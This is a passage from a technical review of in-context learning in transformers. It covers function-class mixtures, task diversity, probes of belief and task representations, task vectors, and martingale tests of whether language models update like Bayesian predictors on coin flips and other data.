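The image task is always classification, although the classes differ. Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, combined different function classes, so their experiments concern the number of such classes. They used the regression set-up and 9.5-million-parameter transformer of Garg and colleagues. For each sequence, they chose a function class and then drew a new function from it.

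In one mixture, half the sequences used dense linear functions of 20 inputs and half used sparse ones with two non-zero coefficients. After 16 examples, the network did about as well on each class as a network trained on that class alone. Networks trained only on sparse functions did poorly on dense ones, and vice versa. Mixtures of linear functions and small neural networks gave similar results. The network therefore needed very few extra examples to choose the right class, as long as both classes were well represented in training. This fits Wakayama and Suzuki's bound, in which uncertainty about the function's class shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

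Networks with 0.2 million and 1.2 million parameters did significantly worse on sparse functions than the full-sized network. For functions with about four non-zero coefficients, the full-sized network's predictions fell between those of the sparse and dense specialists, so it did not always match one or the other.

To see whether networks could combine classes more generally, Yadlowsky and colleagues trained them on straight lines and cosine waves of one input. The networks could fit either class and made reasonable predictions for blends dominated by one, but their predictions became erratic when both contributed substantially, as in an even blend. The networks also failed on waves with frequencies far outside the usual range, which had a probability below one in ten million in training.

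Müller and colleagues' transformer, by contrast, could fit slightly sloped sine curves after training on sines and lines. The results are compatible, because a slightly sloped sine curve is still mostly sine. The outputs in the failed cases had no noise, so a blend of a line and a wave has zero probability under the training mixture and the posterior is undefined. Those failures therefore don't refute the Bayesian account, but Yadlowsky and colleagues report similar findings with noise, where a posterior would exist. Both failures show that training on two classes of functions does not automatically teach a network to add them.

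In *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025) prove that a transformer trained on a mixture of difficulty levels, such as smoother and rougher functions, can adapt to the difficulty of a new task and learn it at the best possible rate. The guarantee holds if the chi-squared divergence of the test distribution from the training distribution is limited. That divergence is infinite if the test tasks have zero probability in training, so the theorem does not cover blends of lines and waves.

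### More function classes shorten the plateau

Adding classes might be expected to make training slower, since the network has more to learn. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, found the opposite. They trained transformers on every combination of six function classes with ten inputs. Two of these were sparse parities, which multiply together two or three hidden inputs, each equal to 1 or −1. Single-class training usually begins with a long plateau in the loss. The table gives the average number of steps before the network left it:

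| Classes trained together | Linear regression | Quadratic regression | Parity of two inputs | Parity of three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,600 | 17,100 | over 1,000,000 | over 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 13,800 | 9,900 | 26,500 | 60,300 |
| 3 | 4,800 | 5,100 | 6,600 | 9,600 |
| 6 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 2,300 | 3,200 |

The total batch size stayed the same, so with six classes, each received a sixth of the sequences. Linear regression therefore left its plateau after about 110 times fewer linear sequences than when trained alone. Plateaus also became shorter when one class supplied half the data, and in two architectures without attention.

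During the plateau, the network learns to identify the function class from the examples. It then answers with the best fixed function for that class, regardless of which function produced the examples. For linear functions with an average weight vector $\mu$, this fixed function is $\mu^{\top}x$, which is also the first useful term in Turnbull and Simon's expansion of the memorising predictor.

Kim and colleagues propose that the classes share some structure that is hard to learn but becomes easier when the network sees it in several forms. To test this, they trained a network on one class until it left the plateau, then switched to another class. The second plateau was shorter. Training first on a retrieval task that an induction head can solve did not shorten the plateau, so the shared structure is not just an induction head. They could not identify the structure.

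Kwon and colleagues support the idea with a proof that, when training tasks come from several overlapping subspaces, a linear attention network first learns the directions the subspaces share and then quickly learns the rest. Adding classes does not always help, however. In one test, adding other classes did not shorten the plateau for sequences generated by random automata, although adding the automata sequences helped the network learn the other classes.

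### Matching the training tasks to the test tasks

The plateau experiments drew test functions from the same classes as the training functions. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) used a single class, linear regression, and varied both the number of tasks and their spread. They drew a finite list of training vectors from a normal distribution with covariance $C_{\text{train}}$ and test vectors from a normal distribution with covariance $C_{\text{test}}$. A covariance matrix describes how much the tasks vary in each direction.

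For one layer of linear attention, they derived the test error in the limit of many dimensions:

$$\text{error}\approx e_{\text{scalar}}+\frac1d\operatorname{tr}(C_{\text{test}}K).$$

The term $e_{\text{scalar}}$ depends on the overall size of the test tasks but not on their directions. The matrix $K$ depends on $C_{\text{train}}$, the number of tasks, the amount of data, the context length and the noise. It has the same principal directions as $C_{\text{train}}$ but in the opposite order, so it gives the most weight to directions in which the training tasks varied least.

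Replacing $K$ with the inverse of $C_{\text{train}}$ gives a simpler measure of misalignment. Suppose the training tasks have variance 1.6 in one direction and 0.4 in another. The misalignment is 1 if the test tasks have the same variances and 2.1 if the variances are swapped. It falls to 0.6 if all the test variance lies in the first direction, so matching the training distribution does not give the lowest error.

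More training tasks reduced the error when the test tasks were well aligned with them, but could increase it when they were not. This is plausibly because a network trained on more tasks learns more precisely which directions are rare, which hurts when the test tasks lie in those directions. Predicting performance from the number of tasks therefore also requires knowing how they are spread.

Letey and colleagues also tested a two-layer transformer with ordinary attention. Across test distributions, the rank correlation with error was 0.99 for their measure and 0.96 for the simpler measure based on the inverse of $C_{\text{train}}$. Most of the predictive power therefore comes from comparing the directions of variation, and the remaining corrections for finite data add little in this test.

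Training on a distribution that differs from the test distribution can sometimes work better than training on the test distribution itself. When there were few training tasks, concentrating them in fewer directions than the test tasks could reduce the error, because the network learned those directions well instead of learning many badly. The advantage weakened as the number of tasks grew, and too much concentration was harmful. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* reports that training distributions with heavier tails, which produce extreme tasks more often, helped when the test tasks were very different from the training tasks, but that this advantage disappeared when there were few training tasks.

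### A new prior for each sequence

In all the experiments above, the network learns one prior over tasks during training and uses it in every test. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, instead drew a new prior for every sequence and had the network infer it from data. Each sequence began with 20 datasets of 50 examples each, and each dataset had its own weight vector drawn from that sequence's prior. Special tokens separated these datasets from the target task, whose weight vector came from the same prior.

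If $\lambda$ denotes the settings of the prior, $D$ the 20 datasets and $C$ the examples from the target task, the ideal forecast is

$$p(y|x,C,D)=\iint p(y|x,w)\,p(w|C,\lambda)\,p(\lambda|C,D)\,dw\,d\lambda .$$

This is the posterior predictive with an extra level, because the network has to infer the prior as well as the task. In the simplest experiments, the weights had variance 1 around a mean drawn uniformly from −8 to 8. Before any target examples arrive, the total variance of a single weight is about 22 without the extra datasets and close to 1 with them.

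In linear regression, the network's predictions closely matched those of a hierarchical Bayesian method that was given the same data and the correct form of the model. A second network, without the extra datasets, did worse. In logistic regression, where the outputs are yes or no, this second network caught up after 20 target examples but not after five, as expected if the prior matters most when there is little other evidence.

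Zhu and colleagues tested whether the network was treating all the data as examples of one task. They kept the target examples the same and changed the earlier datasets. The network's predictions changed with the prior and were much closer to the correct Bayesian forecast than to one that pooled all the examples.

The network could also handle some priors outside its training range. When the mean lay beyond that range and there were few target examples, the network did better than the hierarchical method, which excluded such means. In another experiment, networks trained on light-tailed priors handled moderately heavy tails but failed when the tails were so heavy that the prior had no mean. The hierarchical method failed in nearly the same cases. Including heavier-tailed priors in training solved the problem, so the spread of priors matters, as the spread of tasks does.

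Zhu and colleagues also tried the method on temperature records, using two extra datasets from the same region at other times. When training covered the whole year, the method improved the average negative log-likelihood on new data from −2.02 to −2.33 (lower is better). When they trained on the first half of the year and tested on the second, the score worsened from −0.39 to 7.13 and the mean squared error rose from 0.007 to 1.254. The network had learned relationships between the datasets that did not hold in the second half of the year.

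## How trained networks represent the inferred task

A network's outputs can match the posterior predictive even if nothing inside the network resembles a posterior. If the network does infer the latent task, some of its activations should change as evidence about the task accumulates. Researchers have looked for such activations in networks trained on topic models and hidden Markov models, and in large language models.

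### Probes and swaps

A linear probe estimates a quantity from a network's activations. Let $a$ be the activation vector at some position in the context and $b$ that quantity, such as the posterior over three tasks. A researcher collects many contexts with known values of $b$, finds the matrix $W$ and vector $c$ that bring $Wa+c$ closest to $b$, and tests the fit on new contexts. The probe is linear so that it can do little of the inference itself.

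An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form that later layers could easily use, but not that those layers do use it. Even an untrained network's activations carry some information about its input, so a probe's accuracy means little without such a network for comparison.

Swapping activations between prompts tests whether the network uses the task information they contain. The researcher runs the network on a prompt for task A, replaces one activation with the corresponding one from a prompt for task B, and checks whether the output switches to task B. Gibson and colleagues used such a swap to show that a pooled code for a memorised Markov chain controls the network's forecast. A successful swap shows that the activation can control the output, but the inserted activation may also carry other information from its original prompt or put the network in a state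 that never occurs normally. A failed swap is harder to interpret, because the network may also represent the task elsewhere.

### Topics in weights and activations

Li, Li and Risteski (2023), in *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure*, asked where a transformer stores topics. They used a simplified version of latent Dirichlet allocation in which each word belongs to only one topic. Their one-layer transformer learned to fill in masked words from the rest of the document rather than predict the next word.

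Researchers have worked out what some parts of a network should learn when the others are frozen. If only the word vectors can change, words from the same topic should have more similar vectors, on average, than words from different topics. If the word vectors are fixed and carry no information about topics, the topics are stored in the value matrix, which determines what each attended word contributes to the prediction. With equal attention to every word and a very small penalty on large weights, the best matrix has one value for all same-topic pairs and a lower value for all other pairs. This matrix in effect adds up the frequencies of a topic's words and divides the total equally among them. For example, if 30% of a document comes from a topic with ten words, each of those words gets a probability of about 3%.

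Given this value matrix, the best attention weights are also higher for words from the same topic. When Li and colleagues trained all the weights together, the value matrix grew for about 400 steps before the attention pattern changed much. The key and query matrices determine the attention pattern. Both start near zero, and the gradient for each is proportional to the other, so they change slowly at first.

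Pretrained models showed a similar structure. Li and colleagues fitted 100 topics to Wikipedia text and compared pairs of words that were each highly specific to one topic. In BERT, an early masked language model, word vectors were 1.21 times as similar for same-topic pairs as for other pairs, and attention was 1.32 times as strong. These ratios were 6.44 and 1.40 in RoBERTa, a later model, and both were 1.00 in an untrained BERT.

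These results concern the vocabulary as a whole, and a network could store which words belong together without inferring the topics of a particular document. Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) looked for that inference in *Deep de Finetti*, citing de Finetti's theorem as a reason to expect it. They trained small transformers on 10,000 artificial documents of 100 words each, generated by latent Dirichlet allocation with five topics. A probe estimated each document's topic weights from the final layer. The table shows how often the probe identified the document's largest topic. A higher $\alpha$ means documents mix their topics more evenly, which makes the largest topic harder to identify.

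| Source of the estimate | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=0.8$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word transformer | 82.8% | 75.5% | 70.5% |
| Masked-word transformer | 83.6% | 51.5% | 46.6% |
| Fitted topic model | 87.0% | 82.6% | 79.6% |
| Word vectors trained together with the probe | 85.8% | 80.9% | 79.4% |

The last row gives a reason to be cautious about probes. The method there uses just one vector per word and no language model, yet it beats both transformers. Topic weights depend on word counts, so a probe can do well on almost any representation that records which words occurred.

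Zhang and colleagues therefore trained five transformers on five different topic models and probed each one on all five datasets. If the transformers merely kept the words distinct, the probes should have worked about equally well on every dataset. For next-word transformers, the probes worked well only on data from the topic model used in training. This contrast is evidence that training had put topic structure into the activations, and it is better evidence than the accuracies in the table. The contrast was weaker for masked-word transformers.

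Real documents have no known topic weights, so the probe's target has to come from a fitted topic model. With 20 topics, a probe on GPT-2 Large identified the main topic of 88.5% of Wikipedia articles. Random guessing would give 5%, but a probe on an untrained GPT-2 reached 58.1%. On newsgroup posts, the figures were 62.6% for Llama 2 and 27.3% for the untrained GPT-2. The probe was more accurate at positions where the language model predicted the text better.

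A posterior over the topic weights includes uncertainty as well as a best estimate. An observer should be much less certain of the weights after four words than after 400, even if the best estimate is the same. These probes recovered one set of weights for each document, so they did not test whether the network represents this uncertainty.

### The geometry of beliefs

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the posterior itself, using data from small hidden Markov models. An ideal observer keeps a belief $\eta$, a list of probabilities for the hidden states, and updates it after each token $x$:

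$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf 1} .$$

The entry of $T^{(x)}$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ while emitting $x$. The denominator makes the new probabilities sum to one.

For example, suppose a source repeats the pattern "0, 1, random bit" and the observer does not know where in the pattern the sequence starts. If the first token is a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or the random bit, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. The next token is therefore the random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the second token is also a 1, it must have been the random bit, so the observer knows that a 0 comes next.

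With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For Mess3, a source with three states and three tokens, the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, to the ideal beliefs. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal. The result was similar when they fitted the map on only 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different contexts, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not simply an artifact of fitting high-dimensional data.

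For Mess3, contexts with similar beliefs also have similar next-token forecasts, so the activations might have reflected only the forecasts. A second source emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. An observer can have 36 different beliefs about this source, many with the same next-token forecast, so the effects of beliefs and forecasts can be distinguished. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between beliefs ($R^2=0.95$) but not distances between forecasts ($R^2=0.31$). The full geometry appeared only when the probe used all the layers together.

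A network trained only to predict the next token thus also kept information about later tokens. The repeating source above shows why this is useful. Before any token has appeared, 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after "0, 1", because the next token is the random bit, but the observer then knows that a 0 will follow it. A network that treated the two contexts alike would predict the next token just as well but would do worse on the one after it.

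The representation does not have to be linear. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the second source perfectly without a linear copy of the beliefs. They also did not test whether their networks used the beliefs to perform Bayesian updates. The research group Simplex (2025) has pointed out that each such update depends on the previous one, whereas attention processes the context in parallel. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues found that intermediate representations in simple settings form fractals related to the ideal beliefs but different from them. They attribute the difference to the limits that attention puts on belief updating.

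### Beliefs about several sources

The hidden state of a single source changes with every token, while a latent task stays the same for the whole sequence. Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026), in *The geometry of nonergodic composition*, combined the two by generating each sequence from one of two Mess3 sources with different settings. The sources use the same tokens, so no single token reveals which one is active. The ideal belief covers six hidden states and has the form

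$$\eta=(w_A\,\eta_A,\;w_B\,\eta_B),$$

where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the posterior probabilities of the sources, and $\eta_A$ and $\eta_B$ are the beliefs about the hidden state given each source. For example, if source A has probability 0.9 and its states have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first three entries are 0.45, 0.27 and 0.18. The entries for source B sum to 0.1. As the evidence for A grows, B's triangle shrinks towards a point, so the beliefs about each source form a cone.

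A linear map from the activations of a four-layer transformer recovered this geometry on new contexts with an $R^2$ of about 0.985, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network. The belief has five free numbers and the next-token forecast has only two, so the activations again contained more than the forecast. If the network had stored the source probabilities separately from the beliefs about each source, a linear map could not generally have recovered the products $w_A\eta_A$ and $w_B\eta_B$, so the result shows how the network represents the belief as well as what it represents. Ray and colleagues found that the geometry emerged most cleanly when the initial weights were small.

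### Task vectors in language models

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, looked for inferred tasks in language models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters by moving activations between prompts. After "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model should answer "Yellow". The activation at the last arrow might encode the task, but it could also encode something about corn, so they replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, "Plum", and recorded the activation at the last arrow. They then ran the model on "Corn →" without examples and inserted the recorded activation at the same layer.

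On 18 simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, inserting the vector preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary few-shot prompts. The baseline, with neither examples nor an inserted vector, reached only 10–20%. Hendel and colleagues used separate data to choose the layer, and the best layer was at a similar intermediate depth in every model.

In another experiment, models received examples of one task together with the task vector of another. When the examples mapped each letter to the next one in the alphabet but the vector came from a capitalisation task, the model capitalised the input letter 77% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector 78% and 95% of the time. The vector can therefore override the examples even when the model can attend to them.

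These tasks all had single-token answers, and harder tasks may need more than one vector. The experiments do not show how the model forms the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt, but says the mechanism is still poorly understood.

### Retrieval and extrapolation in one network

Hendel and colleagues used prompts with clear tasks, so they did not test whether task vectors track a posterior. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong did so with small transformers trained on six-sided dice, linear regressions and six-state Markov chains. They define the vector $\theta_k$ for task $k$ as the average activation after a long context from that task, minus the average over all tasks. If the network tracks the posterior, its activation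 after $t$ tokens should be approximately

$$h_t\approx\mu_t+\sum_k\beta_{t,k}\,\theta_k+\nu_{s_t},$$

where $\mu_t$ is the overall average, $\nu_{s_t}$ encodes the current token, and the non-negative weights $\beta_{t,k}$ sum to one and match the posterior over tasks. With three tasks, the task vectors form the corners of a triangle, and the activation should move from near the centre towards one corner as evidence accumulates.

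Networks trained on three tasks mostly behaved this way. The fitted weights closely followed the exact posterior, and the formula explained nearly all the variation in most layers, but its $R^2$ fell to 0.60 and 0.52 in the last two layers of the Markov-chain network. To test whether the weights mattered, Yan and colleagues replaced them with random ones and compared the network's forecasts with the mixtures that the new weights implied. The replacement reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. When the tasks were assigned to the wrong corners of the triangle, the divergence stayed between 0.14 and 0.20. The position within the triangle therefore affects the forecast as a posterior should.

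A triangle is two-dimensional, but a six-sided die has five free probabilities, so a network that represents every possible die in the triangle's plane can't give each die its own position and still recover the probabilities with a smooth function. Yan and colleagues prove more generally that if accurate predictions for new tasks need many more dimensions than the task vectors span, the network must represent some of those tasks outside that span.

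A mixture of three frequent tasks and up to 1,024 rare ones makes it possible to study both kinds of inference in one network. Networks trained on many rare tasks made forecasts closer to those of the generalising predictor. During their training, activations for unseen tasks moved from largely inside the plane of the three frequent tasks to nearly perpendicular to it. This change is more informative than the final angle, because a random vector in 128 dimensions is also nearly perpendicular to any given plane, with on average only 1.6% of its squared length in that plane.

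Yan and colleagues then removed the component of the activations that lay in the plane of the frequent tasks. Next, they used data from held-out rare tasks to search the perpendicular directions for a small subspace that mattered for new tasks, and suppressed that instead. The table shows the damage as a percentage of the improvement that the network normally gains from context. A value above 100% means that the loss was higher than it would be without any help from the context.

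| Data | Plane removed: frequent tasks | Plane removed: unseen tasks | Perpendicular subspace suppressed: frequent tasks | Perpendicular subspace suppressed: unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing random perpendicular directions caused only 2–3% damage to unseen tasks. The search allowed only perpendicular directions, so the result cannot establish that the two subspaces are perpendicular. It does show that the network can recognise frequent tasks and adapt to new ones using largely separate activations. The second subspace also encodes the context statistics that the generalising predictor needs, such as token frequencies for dice. Cagnetta and Christensen left open how representations differ before and after a network specialises. These experiments partly answer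 that question, although they vary the number of rare tasks instead of following one network through both phases.

Similar geometry appeared in pretrained language models. As Llama 3.1 8B processed up to 128 statements by one of three personas, the weight on the correct persona rose from 1/3 to 0.95. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior in this case, and Yan and colleagues did not intervene on the language models, so the evidence is weaker than for the small networks.

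Their framework also fails for some data. In one experiment, the latent task was a string of 20 balanced brackets, which appeared in order, scattered among random tokens. Predicting the next bracket requires tracking which brackets have already appeared. At some positions, the task and the last three brackets together explained almost none of the variation in the activations, because the network encoded the whole sequence of brackets so far. The activations therefore never converged to the sum of a fixed vector for the task and one for the current token.

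### When a readable task does not drive the prediction

A network may use the examples in its prompt without first working out the task. Take the rough estimate of the weight vector from Turnbull and Simon's account of linear regression, which for long prompts and inputs of unit variance is about the average of $y_ix_i$ over the $n$ examples. The prediction for a new input $x$ can then take two forms:

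$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i\Big)^{\!\top}x=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(x_i^{\top}x) .$$

A network can estimate the task's weight vector as the average of $y_ix_i$ and then apply it to the new input. It can also compare the new input with each example and add up the outputs, weighted by similarity. Attention is well suited to this second method, which never forms a weight vector. Both methods give identical predictions, so outputs alone can't distinguish them. A network using the second method might still compute the average of $y_ix_i$ somewhere else, where a probe could read it, but changing that average would not affect the prediction.

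In *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?*, Mittal, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024) tested whether forcing a network to infer the task would help. In their "explicit" model, one transformer compresses the examples into a short vector, and a second network predicts the answer from that vector and the new input. The second network cannot attend to the examples, so it cannot compare the new input with them directly. They compared this model with an ordinary transformer of similar size on tasks including regression, classification, visual puzzles and gene-expression data.

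Both models did well on data like that used in training, and the ordinary transformer was usually slightly better. The explicit model had no general advantage on unfamiliar data either. For regression and classification, the unfamiliar inputs had three times the usual standard deviation. Both models failed this test in regression, and the explicit model did slightly worse. For the puzzles and gene data, the test used new combinations of familiar task components, and both models did fairly well.

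The explicit model usually inferred the correct task, which a linear probe could read from the short vector in most settings, except for some classification tasks and complicated nonlinear functions. Adding a training loss that rewarded a correct readout barely helped. But performance on unfamiliar data improved greatly in most cases when Mittal and colleagues replaced the second network with the true prediction function, such as the product of weights and input in linear regression. The model had found the weights but had not learned to multiply them correctly by inputs outside the training range.

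When Mittal and colleagues changed the task encoded in the explicit model's short vector, its predictions changed to match. The vector therefore controlled the output, even though the model used it badly on distant inputs. They searched the ordinary transformer for activations they could change in the same way and found none that worked, but the search might have missed a code spread over many layers and positions. Yan and colleagues found controllable task vectors in ordinary transformers, but those networks had only a few frequent tasks to recognise, whereas many of Mittal and colleagues' tasks varied continuously.

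## Tests of whether large language models predict as Bayesian inference requires

Researchers test large language models against consequences of Bayesian inference that hold for any prior. They can't compare the models' outputs with those of the memorising and generalising predictors, as they can for small transformers, because nobody has a list of the latent tasks behind the training data. Most of the tests need the exact probability a model gives to each token, which is often unavailable for commercial models. The evidence therefore comes mainly from open models released between 2023 and 2025 and from older GPT models, and does not cover the frontier models of 2026.

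### Two consequences for exchangeable data

Suppose a coin has an unknown probability $\theta$ of landing heads, and a predictor has some prior $p(\theta)$. A sequence of $n$ flips with $h$ heads then has probability

$$\int \theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,p(\theta)\,d\theta ,$$

which depends on the number of heads but not on their order. The forecast for the next flip is a ratio of two such integrals, so it can't depend on the order either. With a uniform prior it is the add-one rule, $(h+1)/(n+2)$. The contexts heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads all give a forecast of 3/5.

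The other consequence concerns how forecasts change. Let $f_n$ be the predictor's probability of heads after $n$ flips. If the predictor generates the next flip from its own forecast and then updates, its average new forecast must equal the old one:

$$\mathbb E[f_{n+1}\,|\,x_{1:n}]=p(x_{n+2}=\text{heads}\,|\,x_{1:n})=p(x_{n+1}=\text{heads}\,|\,x_{1:n})=f_n .$$

The first equality is the rule of total probability, which any model satisfies when it generates its own sequence. The second follows from exchangeability, because swapping the next two flips doesn't change their joint probability. A sequence of forecasts with this property is a martingale. In the example, the forecast of 3/5 rises to 4/6 after heads and falls to 3/6 after tails, and the weighted average is $0.6\times\tfrac46+0.4\times\tfrac36=0.6$.

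Now suppose a model also starts at 0.6 but moves to 0.75 after heads and 0.5 after tails. Its average new forecast is 0.65, so generating a flip raises its forecast of heads on average, even though the flip provides no new information. This is a fault only if the model generates the flips itself. If they come from a real coin that usually lands heads, the forecast should rise.

### How language models update on coin flips

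In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) measured the coin-flip forecasts of open models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2. With no flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads. Telling base models the coin's bias barely helped; they usually still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%. Showing them flips worked better. Three flips considerably improved Llama 3.1 8B's forecasts, but even 100 did not fully correct them.

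The researchers then used sequences of 100 flips in which the probability of heads dropped from 0.75 to 0.25 halfway through. They compared the models' forecasts with a Bayesian rule that gradually discounts old flips. The rule keeps a count $\alpha$ for heads and $\beta$ for tails. At each flip it multiplies both counts by $\gamma$ and then adds one to the count for the observed side. Its forecast probability of heads is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. With $\gamma=1$ this is ordinary Bayesian updating. With a smaller $\gamma$, the total weight of past flips cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is a rough measure of the rule's memory.

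| Model | Fitted $\gamma$ | Memory, in flips |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update in a broadly Bayesian way and that most errors come from poor priors. The fitted values suggest that the updates are a larger problem than the priors, because the effect of a poor prior fades as flips accumulate, while a memory of two flips stays short however long the context is. Discounting older flips is sensible, though, if the coin might change, as it did in this experiment. A Bayesian predictor that expected such changes would also give recent flips more weight, but it would not treat the sequence as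 exchangeable.

The discounted rule also shows that a model can pass a martingale test without treating the data as exchangeable. With $\gamma=0.5$ and starting counts of one, its forecast of heads depends strongly on order: it is 0.44 after heads-heads-tails and 0.81 after tails-heads-heads. Yet the rule satisfies the martingale condition exactly. If the heads count is $\alpha$ and the counts sum to $S$, the current forecast is $m=\alpha/S$, and the average next forecast is $(\gamma\alpha+m)/(\gamma S+1)=m$.

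Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, found a different error when the coin's bias stayed fixed. They gave seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 flips in a conversation, one per turn. The smaller models' forecasts often stayed too close to 0.5. Larger models distinguished the coins better, but their forecasts often moved towards 0 or 1 while the add-one rule's stayed well away from both. An unusual prior is unlikely to explain this after so many flips. If 25 of 100 flips are heads, the add-one rule forecasts 0.25, and adding ten imaginary heads to the prior raises the forecast only to 0.32.

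The same benchmark tests separately whether models can infer a latent task and whether they can use it to make predictions. In one test, the models saw 50 film ratings by a user belonging to one of four types and had to predict the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their rating predictions did not reliably improve. The comparison with the ideal predictor is somewhat unfair because that predictor had each type's full rating distributions, while the models had only the averages. Mittal and colleagues found a similar gap between inferring a task and using it in small networks.

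### Martingale tests on GPT, Llama and Mistral

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, carried out the best-known test of the martingale condition. They used Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B (both from 2023), two sizes of GPT-3 (2020), GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4 (2023). Each model received a set of observations and then generated many continuations. If the model treats the data as exchangeable, the continuations should pass three checks:

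- **No drift.** The average generated value should be the same at every later position.
- **Equal dependence.** A generated value should be equally informative about the next value and about values further ahead.
- **Shrinking uncertainty.** Each continuation gives an estimate of the unknown parameter, such as the coin's bias. The spread of these estimates should shrink roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the number of observations $n$ grows.

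Only the first two follow from the martingale condition. The third compares the model's uncertainty with that of an ordinary Bayesian model. It would detect the discounted coin rule, whose uncertainty stops shrinking because the rule gives old flips less and less weight.

Falck and colleagues ran the same procedure on a reference Bayesian model for all three checks. For coins, the reference had a uniform prior, and replacing it with one that strongly favoured one side hardly changed the range of acceptable results.

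| Data | Observations given | Values generated | Result of the martingale checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Mostly passed, but GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent failures |
| Numbers from a normal distribution | 100 | 50 | All tested models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed |
| Patients with or without a symptom and a disease | 80 | 40 | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed |

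The test with normal distributions did not include GPT-4. GPT-3.5 passed the checks shown for that test, but its forecasts also departed from the reference in other settings. In the uncertainty check with coin flips, the spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the larger GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the reference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse on coin flips than the larger GPT-3 model, possibly because they had undergone instruction tuning.

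Falck and colleagues conclude that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They illustrate the practical risk with a half-finished drug trial. If a company uses a language model to fill in the remaining patients' results, the predicted outcome may depend on the order in which the model fills them in, even though that order has no medical meaning.

The failures on long runs of coin flips are the weakest evidence, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues allowed for this by favouring short continuations and removing outliers. The failures on normally distributed numbers and patient records are harder to dismiss, because those continuations were shorter.

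A predictor can be Bayesian without treating a list of numbers as exchangeable, because its prior may include sources in which order matters. For example, some lists of coin flips on the web were made up by people, who tend to alternate between heads and tails too often. The predictions of a Bayesian predictor trained on such text should depend somewhat on order. The tests therefore rule out exact Bayesian inference with an exchangeable model of the data, which is what a user would want for a drug trial, but not Bayesian inference over a broader class of sources. The dispute over whether regression networks are "non-Bayesian" also depended on which prior critics had in mind.

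### What order sensitivity costs

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that the models fail the exact tests but argue that the size of the failure matters more. They measure it by code length, the number of bits needed to encode the data using the language model's forecasts. When the data come from the Bayesian reference model, the average number of extra bits per observation is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the reference forecast $b$ and the language model's forecast.

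Let $q_g$ be the model's forecast when it receives the examples in order $g$, and let $\bar q$ be the average of its forecasts over all orders. Then

$$\mathbb E_g\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,q_g)\big]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,\bar q)+J,\qquad J\ge 0 .$$

The term $J$ is the extra loss from relying on one arbitrary order. For example, suppose the correct forecast is 0.6 and a model gives 0.5 for one order and 0.7 for the other. The average forecast is correct, so the first term on the right-hand side is zero. Using a single order adds about 0.03 bits of loss on average, all of it due to order sensitivity.

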